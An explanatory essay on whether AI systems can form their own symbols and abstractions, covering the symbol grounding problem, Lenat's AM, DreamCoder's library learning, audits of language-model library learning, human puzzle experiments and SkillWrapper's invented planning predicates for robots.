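# Whether AI systems can form symbolic models and abstractions without human help

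## What it would mean for a machine to form its own symbols

A symbolic model is an explicit description of how something works, made of symbols and rules, from which a reader or a program can derive predictions. Newton's laws of motion and the rulebook for chess are both examples. For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), programmers chose the terms and rules of such models, and computers worked out the consequences. Since the 1970s, researchers have also built programs that create their own terms and rules, but they still disagree about how much of the credit belongs to the programs.

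The first claim at issue is that software cannot form meaningful symbolic models unless people intervene. The second, which builds on it, is that a human and a machine together can do more than either can alone, because each has something the other lacks. The second claim does not strictly follow from the first, since a machine that needs people might still slow a good mathematician down. It could also be true if the first were false, because a machine that needs no help might still gain from a partner. Only experiments that compare people, machines and human-machine pairs can settle the second claim. The first is harder to test because "symbolic", "meaningful" and "intervene" each have several senses, and the answer depends on which senses are meant.

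### Symbols, variables and abstractions

Suppose someone hears "dog cat dog" and then "red blue red", and has to guess what comes after "moon river". Most people will guess "moon".

The words are symbols. A symbol is a token with an arbitrary form that stands for something and that rules can combine with other symbols. The sound of "dog", for example, does not resemble a dog. The listener has noticed the pattern A-B-A, in which A is a variable, a symbol that can stand for any of many things. The pattern is also an abstraction, a representation that keeps what several cases share, drops the rest, and works again on new cases. Here it drops the animals and colours and keeps the return of the first word. Together with the rule that the third word equals the first, the pattern forms a very small symbolic model, because it can make predictions about words the listener has never heard in this game.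 A program that had only stored the two earlier strings could not predict the word after "moon river", and one that had learned which words tend to follow "river" might predict "bank" rather than "moon".

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, proposed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that a machine which stores symbols, joins them into expressions and runs processes that turn expressions into other expressions has the means for general intelligence, given enough size and the right organisation. They also proposed the converse, that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. Together these claims form the physical symbol system hypothesis, which leaves open where useful symbols come from. In the programs of that period, the programmer supplied them.

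### What "meaningful" can mean

On the least demanding reading, a representation is meaningful if it plays a causal role in the system. Newell and Simon's notion of designation comes close to this. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Researchers can test for a causal role by altering or deleting the representation and checking whether behaviour changes as they would expect from its supposed content. If A currently stands for "moon" and an experimenter could replace "moon" with "lamp", the system's guess should become "lamp". A pattern that an observer can find in a system's internals fails this test if removing it doesn't change the system's behaviour.

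A stricter standard also considers whether the symbols correspond to anything in the world, and who supplies the link. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) compared a purely symbolic program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more characters and never to a thing. If such a program prints a sentence about a cat, the sentence is about a cat because people read it that way; its meaning is, in Harnad's words, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". *Machines of Meaning* (2024) attributes this problem to how people build classical AI systems. The designer does all of the grounding by deciding which aspects of the world to leave out and what the remaining tokens stand for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) separates Harnad's worry from the philosopher John Searle's better-known Chinese Room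 argument. Searle argued against the idea that a computer understands anything, whereas Harnad asked only how symbols inside a machine could mean something without an outside interpreter, a question he thought had an answer.

His answer works from the bottom up, starting with two kinds of non-symbolic representation that a system needs. Iconic representations preserve the shape of what its senses take in and let it tell one input from another. Categorical representations pick out the features that stay constant across a category, so that it can identify a horse as a horse. The names of these categories form a basic set of grounded symbols, and, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises the proposal, the system can get the rest by combining them. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "a horse with stripes".

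A machine with sensors still depends on people. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) considers a robot that learns to link words to things through communication, and asks for whom its "communicative success" is a success, since the programmers defined success and found the settings that produce it. The human contribution has therefore moved from the vocabulary to the goal. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), text is no better a source of grounding, because words on a page are as ungrounded as any other symbols. Whether neural networks simply inherit their symbols from human data is a related question, and the answer depends on what training leaves inside them.

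A third reading comes from semiotics, the study of signs. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen et al., 2021), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's view that a symbol means something *to someone*. A portrait refers to its subject by likeness, and smoke refers to fire by physical connection, but a flag stands for a country only because people agree that it does. On this reading, a machine has symbols to the extent that it behaves like a participant in such agreements. The relevant abilities, each of which comes in degrees, are picking up existing conventions, making new ones, adjusting one symbol's meaning in the light of others, changing a meaning on purpose, and explaining why its own reasoning steps make sense.

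Santoro and colleagues applied their criteria to the systems of 2021 and found that almost all of them could pick up conventions but almost none could make them. Some programs had built useful abstractions, but only in very simple domains with an algebraic structure. Language models could unite disparate ideas under a new concept when prompted, but showed little sign that they would do so in pursuit of a goal. Santoro and colleagues suggested that stronger evidence might be a model that constructs a new mathematical concept to prove something, or a team of software agents that invents its own terms so that opponents cannot follow its plans. Their criteria are less dated than their findings, which describe systems that are now five years old.

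The first claim depends largely on which of these readings is chosen. If meaning requires agreement with people, then a machine cannot have meaningful symbols without people, and the claim is true by definition and uninformative. Santoro and colleagues take a weaker position. They allow that an interpreter may settle a convention "simply internally", and they recommend immersion in human culture as the best route to fluent symbol use but do not call it the only one. If meaning requires only that a symbol play a causal role, the claim is empirical, and a single good counterexample would refute it. The grounding reading falls between these two, because the claim then depends almost entirely on who set up the link between symbol and world.

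### Five ways to intervene

"Intervene" is just as loose a word. People contribute to a system in at least five ways:

- They supply examples, the cases it learns from, such as sentences, recorded games or solved problems.
- They supply a starting vocabulary: the concepts and basic operations in place before it begins (its primitives), and the notation that expresses them.
- They set the goal, which can be as exact as a score in a game or as vague as "find something interesting".
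- They give guidance during the work, by hinting, correcting or choosing the next problem.
- They judge the result, deciding which outputs deserve a name and which ones to discard.

A system can do without one of these kinds of human help but rely heavily on another, and a report of its success may mention only the help it did without. The classic case is AM, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, partly because Lenat was so candid about the help it relied on.

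### AM and the discovery of numbers

*AM* (Lenat, 1976), a Stanford doctoral thesis, described a program of the same name that proposed new concepts in elementary mathematics. AM began with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, such as deletion, union and equality. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most slots were blank. AM also had 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for filling in the blanks, defining new concepts and rating how interesting a concept was. It kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and repeatedly carried out the task with the best reasons. Lenat had put in nothing about numbers or proof.

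AM reached numbers after searching for examples of equal sets and finding very few, since two sets chosen without much care are rarely equal. Equality is a predicate, a statement about objects that is true or false in a given state, and AM had a heuristic for weakening predicates that rarely held. The weaker version of equality held for any two collections of the same size, which is a rudimentary form of number, and AM went on from there to arithmetic.

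AM reached the primes through two more heuristics. One was to consider the inverse of any interesting operation, which for multiplication gives the divisors of a number. The other was to look at extreme cases, and the numbers with the fewest divisors are more or less the primes. AM then examined the ways of writing a number as a product of primes, found exactly one way in every example it tried, and recorded this as a conjecture. The human user renamed it "the unique factorization theorem".

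Lenat judged about 130 of the roughly 200 new concepts acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen of those significant. He called the other sixty or seventy "real losers". He also counted two moments of real insight and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection".

AM could work without human guidance during a run, but it relied on other kinds of human help. The discoveries Lenat reported all came from unguided runs, and even the best steering by a user could only make AM two or three times faster. AM also made its own examples by running its definitions. Lenat, however, chose the vocabulary and wrote the rules for what counted as interesting, which served AM as a goal. He also decided afterwards which concepts were winners. The heuristics are hard to classify. They came from mathematicians, and Lenat compared them to "compiled hindsight".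 Even the unguided runs therefore used guidance that people had given beforehand.

Lenat recognized that whoever wrote the heuristics might unconsciously build in a path to a result they already knew, and that a user who knew the result might give it away through hints. He therefore counted an idea as new only if neither of them had known it, and two ideas qualified. One was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. AM proposed the set and found a regularity in how its members factor, and Lenat worked out a small theory by hand. It later turned out that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915. The other idea, a curiosity, was that any angle up to 180 degrees lies within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes are prime numbers of degrees.

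The divisor episode is also early evidence for the second claim. Lenat wrote that AM and a human together could sometimes produce better research than either alone, and he suspected that this might be the ultimate way to use such systems. The evidence is weak because it is a single episode reported by the program's author.

Lenat also ran experiments on AM that give some idea of which of his contributions mattered. He had given each starting concept a number for its worth, set by hand. When he reset all of these numbers to 200, AM made much the same major discoveries in the same order, though each took about three times as long, so his tuning mostly made AM faster. The choice of starting concepts mattered more. When he removed just one, equality, AM never arrived at numbers. In a third experiment he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, and AM went on to define congruent and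 similar triangles with its general heuristics unchanged.

### How much of the work did Lisp do?

AM developed concepts a few levels above set theory and then stalled. The thesis attributed this to a lack of new heuristics, since the old ones were of little use in the new fields AM had opened up and it could not write more. Lenat spent the following years on a successor, EURISKO, meant to discover heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts. This proved much harder than he expected, and the difficulty drew attention to an easily overlooked human contribution.

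AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language built around lists, and made new concepts by editing that code. This worked so well because a small edit could turn one good mathematical idea into another, as in the step from equality to number. A natural way to define equal lists in Lisp is that either both lists are empty, or both have a first item, the first items match, and the remaining lists are equal. Deleting the condition that the first items match leaves a test that holds exactly when the two lists have the same length.

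Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), attributed the high rate of useful concepts found by his earlier program AM to a deep relationship between Lisp and mathematics. When he applied the same kinds of edit to heuristics written in Lisp, the resulting rules were almost always useless, and often worse than useless. The edits became productive again after he designed a new language for heuristics, in which a small change usually gave another sensible heuristic. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), then asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. If small edits in a notation tend to produce good ideas, then whoever designed the notation has already done much of the discovery.

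Nobody established how large a part Lisp played in AM's performance. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained in *AM: a case study in AI methodology* that the program performed impressively but its techniques were obscure. In an online posting of October 1987, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich compared the thesis's explanation with the Lisp explanation and pointed out that no one had done the follow-up studies that might have decided between them. He called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure because those studies were missing. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise had not appeared.

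AM did derive its numbers, which no one had put in. But the Lisp explanation means that the list of 115 concepts understates AM's starting vocabulary. The same caution applies to any system whose makers chose a convenient notation.

### Who did the abstracting

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made a more general version of this objection. They argued that traditional AI programs start from representations that people have coded by hand, and so skip "high-level perception", their term for making sense of a mass of raw data in terms of concepts. They criticized BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws. To find Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, BACON worked from a table of distances and periods, whereas Kepler did not start with a table from which the irrelevant data had been removed. They also criticized the Structure-Mapping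 Engine, which finds analogies by matching two descriptions that a person has already broken down into objects and relations. In a passage quoted in *Spontaneous Analogy by Piggybacking on a Perceptual System*, they wrote that if a program finds a correspondence because someone gave it the right structures, its victory "becomes somewhat hollow".

They also did not accept that a separate module could supply the representations later, because they thought perception could not be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle. Researchers who work on structure mapping disagree. They hold that matching is a distinct process that runs the same way in every domain, and that studying it separately from whatever builds the descriptions is useful.

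The objection also applies to AM, although it was not one of the two programs they singled out. AM worked with sets and lists that were already divided into distinct members, with equality defined. Lenat had planned to give it intuitions drawn from simulated everyday scenes but abandoned the plan, so AM never had to discover that a heap of marbles can be counted.

People do not start from raw data either. An infant is born with senses and a brain shaped by evolution, and learns words from people who already use them. Santoro and colleagues describe how much of this learning is social: children work out who will know a word, what a speaker intends, and when a speaker is too unreliable to trust about the name of a thing. Mathematicians also get their heuristics from other people. Lenat remarked that a major purpose of university mathematics is to instil in students the same rules of thumb that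 he had given to AM. A standard that disqualifies AM because it was given its starting point would also disqualify nearly every mathematician.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands no human input at all, but a weak argument that AM and a student are in the same position. Both inherit ideas from people, but the student goes on to form new heuristics, which AM could not do. The student can also apply the idea of number to apples, whereas AM's numbers applied to structures in its own memory.

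Four questions apply to any system that appears to form its own symbols. What did people supply, counting all five kinds of input and the notation? What did the machine form that was not already there? Does the system use what it formed, so that its behaviour would change if the new representation were different? Does the abstraction carry over to cases outside the ones it came from? AM does fairly well on the last two. It used its concept of primes directly in later conjectures, and one of these, about sums of primes, led it to the result about angles.

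## DreamCoder: programs that build a library of reusable parts

AM stalled because it could define new concepts but could not write new heuristics for finding more. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) described a system meant to improve its search with experience. The system solves problems by writing short programs. As it solves them, it adds new functions to the language it writes in and trains a neural network to predict which functions the next problem will need.

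A task for DreamCoder is usually a handful of examples, such as lists of numbers paired with the same lists in sorted order. The system has to find a program that turns each input into its output. Such a program is a small symbolic model, since it also gives answers for lists that were not among the examples. Trying every program, starting with the shortest, soon becomes impractical because the number of candidates multiplies with each added token. In earlier systems, engineers dealt with this by designing a special language for each domain, in which the useful programs were short, and a search method to go with it. DreamCoder learns much of the language and the search method itself.

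### One cycle of learning

Each cycle has a waking phase and two sleeping phases, loosely named after what happens in human sleep.

During its wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve its tasks. Its neural network takes a task's examples and estimates how likely each function is to appear in the solution. The system then tests candidate programs on the examples, from most to least probable, and keeps the best solutions, up to five per task.

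In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for parts that its solutions share. Programs that do similar things can look quite different, which often hides the shared parts, so DreamCoder first rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. There are about 10<sup>14</sup> ways to rewrite the two programs within the limits set, which DreamCoder can store compactly and search in minutes. Some of the rewritten forms share the structure "do something to every element", where the "something" is a variable. Programmers call this function *map*. Adding it to the library shortens both programs, as well as later programs that work through a list.

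In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains the network. People supply only 100 to 200 tasks in a typical domain, too few to train a large network, so the system makes more. It combines library functions at random, runs the resulting programs to produce new problems, solves those, and trains the network to predict the solutions. Half of the training material comes from these "dreams" and half from real tasks the system has already solved. The cycle then repeats with a larger library, which lets solutions take fewer steps, and a better network, which leaves fewer options worth trying at each step.

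### What earns a place in the library

DreamCoder adds a function if doing so lowers the total description length. As *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) writes it, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\text{library}) + \sum_i L(\text{program}_i \mid \text{library})$$

The first term is the length of the library, and the second is the total length of all the solutions when they can call library functions. DreamCoder measures length in bits. A program with probability *p* has a length of −log₂ *p*, so more probable programs are shorter. Counting tokens is enough to show how the trade-off works.

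Suppose a fragment of eight tokens occurs three times in the solutions. Written out each time, it costs 24 tokens. Stored once and called three times, at one token per call, it costs 8 + 3 = 11. If the fragment occurs only once, storing it costs 9 tokens instead of 8, and it should stay out of the library. In general, a fragment of *k* tokens used *n* times costs *kn* without the library and *k* + *n* with it, so an eight-token fragment pays for itself at the second use. (A function with a variable, such as *map*, saves somewhat less, because each call must also state what fills the variable.)

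This one criterion serves the same purpose as AM's many hand-written rules about what is interesting. But people still influence the decision, because what recurs depends on which tasks they choose.

### What DreamCoder built

Ellis and colleagues tried the system in eight domains. These six show most clearly what they supplied and what it added:

| Domain | Tasks | Supplied at the start | Added by DreamCoder |
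|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 218 problems | General list operations, including *map* | Filtering, maximum, *n*th largest element |
| Text editing | 128 for training, 108 for testing | General list operations | One library for all the editing tasks |
| Drawing | 160 images | A pen, control flow, arithmetic on angles and distances | Polygons, circles, spirals, radial symmetry |
| Block towers | 107 towers | A simulated hand, control flow | Arches, staircases, bridges |
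| Physics | 60 laws and identities | Arithmetic, a few list operations | Vector operations, an inverse-square schema |
| Basic programming | 20 exercises | A few Lisp operations from 1959, recursion | *Map*, filtering, counting and other standard functions |

The other two domains were text patterns, such as phone numbers and prices, and equations for curves.

When learning to process lists, DreamCoder built new concepts from earlier ones. It first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest element, and used that in turn to find the *n*th largest. Finally, it sorted a list by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls but would have 32 if written in the starting language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find that longer version.

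In text editing, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of the test problems within ten minutes each before learning and 79.6% afterwards. That gain comes from both the library and the network. To separate their effects, Ellis and colleagues tested versions that lacked one or the other, as well as versions that stored whole solutions without compressing them. The full system solved the most unseen tasks in every domain. In drawing and tower building it solved nearly all of them, while no alternative solved more than 60%. The library therefore passes the causal test, because DreamCoder uses what it stores and solves fewer tasks without it.

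For physics, DreamCoder received numerical data generated from known equations, and after eight cycles it had found 93% of the equations. Without being given vectors or forces, it first built vector operations such as the inner product, and then a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. However, people took the equations from exam "cheat sheets" and produced data for each one separately, so the complaint about BACON's tidy table also applies here.

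DreamCoder had the least to start with in the programming exercises. While working through 20 introductory exercises, it rediscovered *fold*, which combines the elements of a list into one result (as in adding them up), and then its opposite, *unfold*. It then defined its other recursive functions in terms of those two. This took about five days on 64 processors, or roughly a year of computing time. The starting language was again the list-based Lisp, and fold and unfold are the most basic operations on lists. The reservation about AM's notation therefore applies here too, although DreamCoder's list of starting operations is short and published.

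Ellis and colleagues did not claim that DreamCoder learned from nothing. They thought starting from so little was "unlikely to be our best route to AI" and preferred to build in rich general knowledge and let the system specialise. People also supplied the tasks and fitted the network's design to each domain. During a run, DreamCoder needed no guidance because it could check its programs against the examples. Its abstractions carried over to unseen tasks, but only within one domain at a time. The researchers left a single library for many domains to future work.

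### The single-use library

Large language models, neural networks trained to predict text, seemed to offer an easier way to build a library of reusable parts. They can already write code and proofs, so a designer can ask one to save useful functions and look them up later. Papers on several such systems reported higher scores. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether two of these systems used their libraries at all.

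One was LEGO-Prover, which writes proofs for the proof checker Isabelle and stores lemmas, small proved results that can be used in larger proofs. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them were in the model's input when it produced successful proofs, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. A looser search, for the lemma's name alone, found six that appeared in two solutions and none that appeared in three. The other system, TroVE, stores Python functions while it answers mathematics questions. Its final libraries held 15 functions, two of which were reused in correct answers across 3,201 questions. A test for perfect squares was reused once and a test for primes twice.

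Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then disabled the sharing. LEGO-Prover solved one fewer problem on a sample of 12, and TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects tested. The researchers suggested that the higher scores came from retrying failed steps and taking a majority vote over many answers.

Two follow-ups in 2025 suggested that the gains came from using more computation. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, estimated that one LEGO-Prover attempt uses about six times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler system with no library, and 14 times as much with one of the models. With equal computation, the simpler system did at least as well. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, made a similar comparison between TroVE and plain code-writing. TroVE had scored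 20% in the original comparison, and plain code-writing 12%. Given the same 15 attempts per question as TroVE, plain code-writing reached 24%, while TroVE reached 25% after the researchers also fixed a fault in how it picked answers.

The three papers, which share an author, give strong evidence about two systems but weaker evidence about language models in general. The models are now old, and according to the 2024 audit, the test questions might be too varied for a library to help. The model may also not have needed a library, since the code that models are trained on contains many tests for primes. Still, the token example suggests what went wrong. DreamCoder would have rejected a lemma with one use or none, because storing it would add more length to the library than it would remove from the programs. LEGO-Prover kept thousands of lemmas that it never gave the model for its successful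 proofs.

### Libraries that get used

Some later systems reintroduced selection. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents LIBRARIAN, a system for tidying existing code. It uses a language model to propose several ways to rewrite a group of programs around shared functions. It discards rewrites that fail more tests than the original and keeps the one with the shortest description length, measured by how predictable the code is to a second language model. On solutions to programming contests, it cut the description length by 47%. Programs called each library function about five times on average, though 38% of the functions were used only once. Ordinary coding agents did worse, and on larger projects they usually made the code longer. One agent would write a library and import it, then write the same code again instead of calling the library.

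*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct reply to the audit, and Si worked on both. It has a language model alternate between waking and sleeping phases, as DreamCoder does. The system starts with an empty library and tries to prove about 100 training theorems, breaking hard ones into smaller steps. It then groups similar steps, has the model propose a more general lemma for each group, checks the proofs, and removes unused lemmas. The library stays below 100 lemmas.

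An average of 58% of the lemmas across three areas of mathematics were used on theorems outside the training set, and they contributed to 71% of the successful proofs. The system proved 104 of 154 inequalities with the library and 55 without it. The selection method mattered as much as having a library, because a version that skipped the grouping step built a bloated library and proved only 53.

The lemmas were reused more for inequalities, where 35 lemmas had 93 uses, than in number theory, where 29 lemmas had 37 uses and at least 21 of them were used only once in the test. Even a single use shows some transfer, since the lemma came from a different set of theorems. But Zhang and colleagues note that the lemmas are typically well-known theorems. The model had probably seen many of them in training, in which case DreamProver's contribution was to identify which known results are worth keeping.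 DreamCoder's *fold* was also well known, but no part of DreamCoder had been trained on text about it.

Agents that do practical computer work now keep libraries of "skills", which are files of written instructions, sometimes with code. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared skills written by people with skills that agents wrote for themselves. On three combinations of model and harness (the software that gives the model its tools), human-written skills raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points, while self-written ones lowered it by 8 to 11.5. Some agents never opened the files they had written, some spent effort writing skills that they needed for the task itself, and some of the advice was wrong but stated confidently. However, these agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no solutions to compress. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that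 one coding agent, Codex, did better with its own skills than without any on the 47 tasks those skills covered. One skill described there includes the exact file format that the task's automatic checker required, so it is of little use for other tasks.

### How people build libraries

People also save some intermediate results and discard others, and two experiments from 2026 recorded which ones they saved. In both, players had to reproduce black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid. They started with a few shapes, such as a line, a diagonal and a triangle, which they could add, subtract, overlap, invert or reflect. They could save any intermediate result as a "helper" and use it in later puzzles.

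Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026), in *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, gave 30 people the same 14 puzzles in order of increasing difficulty. Participants solved 92.4% of the puzzles and created 470 helpers, which they used in 21% of the steps on the first puzzle and 87% on the last. A search program without a library solved only the first six puzzles within its budget, while one that saved each finished pattern solved all 14. The time people took on a puzzle had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of candidates the second program had to examine. It had no reliable relation to the length of the solution in basic shapes, since a long pattern was quick to build if the right helper already existed.

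In that sequence each pattern extended an earlier one, so anyone who saved past solutions would have done well. The results therefore can't show whether people saved patterns because they had used them before or because they expected to use them again. In the token example, a learner who counts only past solutions should not store the eight-token fragment after one use, because storing it would bring the total to 9 tokens instead of 8. A learner who expects two more uses should store it at once, because the total would then be 11 tokens instead of 24.

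Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, designed a second sequence to separate the two. Its 16 patterns came in groups of four, and each group applied the same four operations to one hidden shape. Finding and saving that shape made the whole group easy, whereas saving finished patterns helped little. The researchers compared people's most popular helpers with those of the language model GPT-5.2 and those of a DreamCoder-style program, which chose whatever best shortened the solutions so far. They scored the helpers by how much these would shorten the solutions to the entire sequence, including puzzles still to come.

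People came close to the best possible choice on both the older sequence and the new one. The DreamCoder-style program also came close on the older sequence but did worse than people on the new one. GPT-5.2 did worse than people on both, even when it could see the earlier puzzles. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose abstractions for the tasks they expect to face.

These results call for caution. The older sequence seems to reuse the data from Zhao and colleagues, since the puzzles, accuracy and average age all match, which would make the total about 60 participants rather than 90. The paper's main text gives 30 people for each sequence, but an appendix gives 26 and 25 after exclusions. The human helpers were the ones a whole group chose most often, and these may be better than a typical individual's choices. Nobody has yet built the program that the conclusion calls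 for, which would predict future puzzles and choose its helpers accordingly. The case for anticipation rests on the failure of the alternatives, and GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting.

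## Robots that invent the predicates they plan with

DreamCoder kept a function if it made programs shorter. Instead, a robot that plans needs abstractions that let it predict whether an action will succeed.

Suppose a household robot has to unlock a door, open it and fetch a cup from the next room. Its cameras and joint sensors produce thousands of numbers every second, and most of them, such as those that record the door's colour, are irrelevant to the task. Planning programs therefore work with predicates that matter to the task, such as "the door is locked". They describe each action with an operator, which lists the predicates that must hold beforehand (preconditions) and those that the action makes true or false (effects). Pouring tea, for example, has the precondition "the robot is holding the teapot" and the effect "the mug is full". Given a set of operators, a starting state and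 a goal, standard software can usually find a plan in a fraction of a second.

Engineers used to write the predicates and operators by hand, along with the code that uses sensor data to check whether each predicate is true. This took expertise, and the result often suited only one robot in one setting. For example, a gripper that grasps objects from above needs a predicate for whether anything is on top of them, while one that grasps from the side may not. If the engineer forgets such a condition, the planner produces plans that fail.

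### How skills determine symbols

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) showed how to derive a robot's planning vocabulary from its skills. A skill is a ready-made routine, such as "unlock the door", that handles the motor control. To evaluate plans, the robot needs symbols for the states in which each skill can start and the states it leads to. The researchers proved that these symbols are necessary and sufficient for planning when skills have predictable results.

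In the door example, let *S* be the set of states in which the robot might begin. Let *I*(unlock) and *I*(open) be the start sets of the two skills, and let *R*(*S*, unlock) be every state that unlocking can produce from *S*. The plan "unlock, then open" is sound if

$$S \subseteq I(\text{unlock}) \quad\text{and}\quad R(S, \text{unlock}) \subseteq I(\text{open})$$

where ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". Suppose unlocking always leaves the gripper 10 to 20 cm from the handle. If opening works from up to 25 cm away, every result of unlocking lies in the start set of opening, and the plan is sound. If opening works only from up to 15 cm, some results lie outside the start set, so the plan can fail even if it worked the first time. The robot would then need another skill in between, such as "move to the handle".

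The planner needs only a predicate that is true when the state lies in a given set and false otherwise, not the exact distance. If opening works only up to 15 cm, a single symbol covering both 12 and 18 cm would be too coarse, and separate symbols for 11 and 12 cm would be useless for these skills. Such a symbol also has some of the grounding that Harnad asked for, because what the robot can do links it to the world.

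*Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, concluded that this removes the problem of designing symbols in advance. But whoever chooses the skills also determines which distinctions the symbols must make. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) pointed out that adding new skills requires a new representation.

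### How SkillWrapper invents a predicate

Some earlier systems learned their symbols directly from data, but people found them hard to read. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gets its predicates in English from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and replies in text. The team used GPT-5. The system starts with a fixed set of skills but no predicates, operators or practice tasks, and it can observe whether each attempt at a skill succeeds.

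SkillWrapper first collects experience. GPT-5 proposes sequences of skills, including some expected to fail. The system favours sequences with a useful mix of expected successes and failures, and those with rarely tested combinations of skills. The robot carries out a sequence and records an image before and after each skill.

The system then looks for cases that its current predicates cannot explain. Suppose the robot can pick up lettuce from a board but fails when a bun is on top of the lettuce. If the current model predicts success in both cases, it lacks a predicate that separates them. SkillWrapper shows GPT-5 the two cases and asks for such a predicate. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-5 proposed "top surface clear", which is true of an object when nothing is resting on it. SkillWrapper also asks for a new predicate when a success and a failure appear to have had the same effect. The robot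 needed this second check to model spreading peanut butter, because no other skill depended on the result.

A proposed predicate then has to pass a test on all of the robot's recorded transitions. GPT-5 looks at the images to judge where the predicate holds, and SkillWrapper works out what the operators would be if it were added. To check preconditions, for example, SkillWrapper counts how often at least one operator applies before a success and no operator applies before a failure. It keeps the predicate if the score exceeds a threshold, which was 60% in the kitchen and 50% on physical robots. These thresholds are lenient, but they still require a predicate to help with more than the two cases that prompted it.

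To build an operator, SkillWrapper groups successful attempts that had the same effect and keeps the conditions they share. For example, a robot might pick up a bottle from a table and later an apple. Once a variable replaces "bottle" and "apple", the two attempts have the same effect: the object is no longer on the table, and the robot is holding it. They also share the preconditions that the object was on the table and the robot's hand was free. The resulting operator leaves out a banana that was nearby both times. It also applies to objects of the same type that the robot has never picked up.

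### What the proofs guarantee

Yang and colleagues call a model correct if it captures exactly where each skill works and which states it leads to when it succeeds. They prove that a correct model learned by SkillWrapper is sound, meaning its plans have the predicted results, and complete, meaning it contains a plan whenever the skills allow one. Their definition of soundness excludes plans in which two operators for the same skill apply at once but predict different effects. They also prove that, once SkillWrapper has resolved all the conflicting cases it identified, its model matches every recorded attempt on where skills work and whether they succeed.

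A further theorem concerns how the error shrinks as data accumulates. In its simplest form, after *K* rounds of data collection,

$$P(\text{average error} > \varepsilon) \le |H|\,e^{-K\varepsilon}$$

where |*H*| is the number of models that the system could have produced. The right-hand side approaches zero as *K* grows, but the kitchen experiments used only five rounds. With *K* = 5 and an error of 10%, *e*<sup>−0.5</sup> is about 0.61, so even two candidate models would give a limit above 1, which rules nothing out.

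The theorem also assumes that GPT-5 always judges correctly whether a predicate holds. In the robot experiments, its accuracy was 86.7% for a one-armed robot and 98.5% for a two-armed one. A single error can make a plan fail. This also means that the predicates pass the causal test, since changing their values changes what the robot does.

### How well the plans worked

The simulated kitchen had five skills: picking up, placing, stacking, cutting and cooking. Yang and colleagues tested the learned models on 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones that needed up to 15 steps, and 10 impossible ones that the planner should recognise as such. These are the average success rates:

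| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without its rules for choosing sequences | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| The simulator's built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| A vision-language model choosing each action directly | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| GPT-5 inventing predicates in batches from all the images | 23% | 2% | 63% |
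| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The simulator's predicates did poorly on hard problems even though people had designed them to describe every possible state. They included nothing equivalent to "top surface clear", so the planner often tried to take objects from the bottom of a stack. When GPT-5 invented predicates in batches, it produced too many, which gave the operators so many unnecessary preconditions that most workable plans looked impossible. Random exploration scored perfectly on impossible problems for a similar reason, because its models were too incomplete to solve much at all. SkillWrapper also sometimes had too many predicates. Once, a single extra predicate, "on cutting board", split the data into groups too small to reveal which preconditions were accidental.

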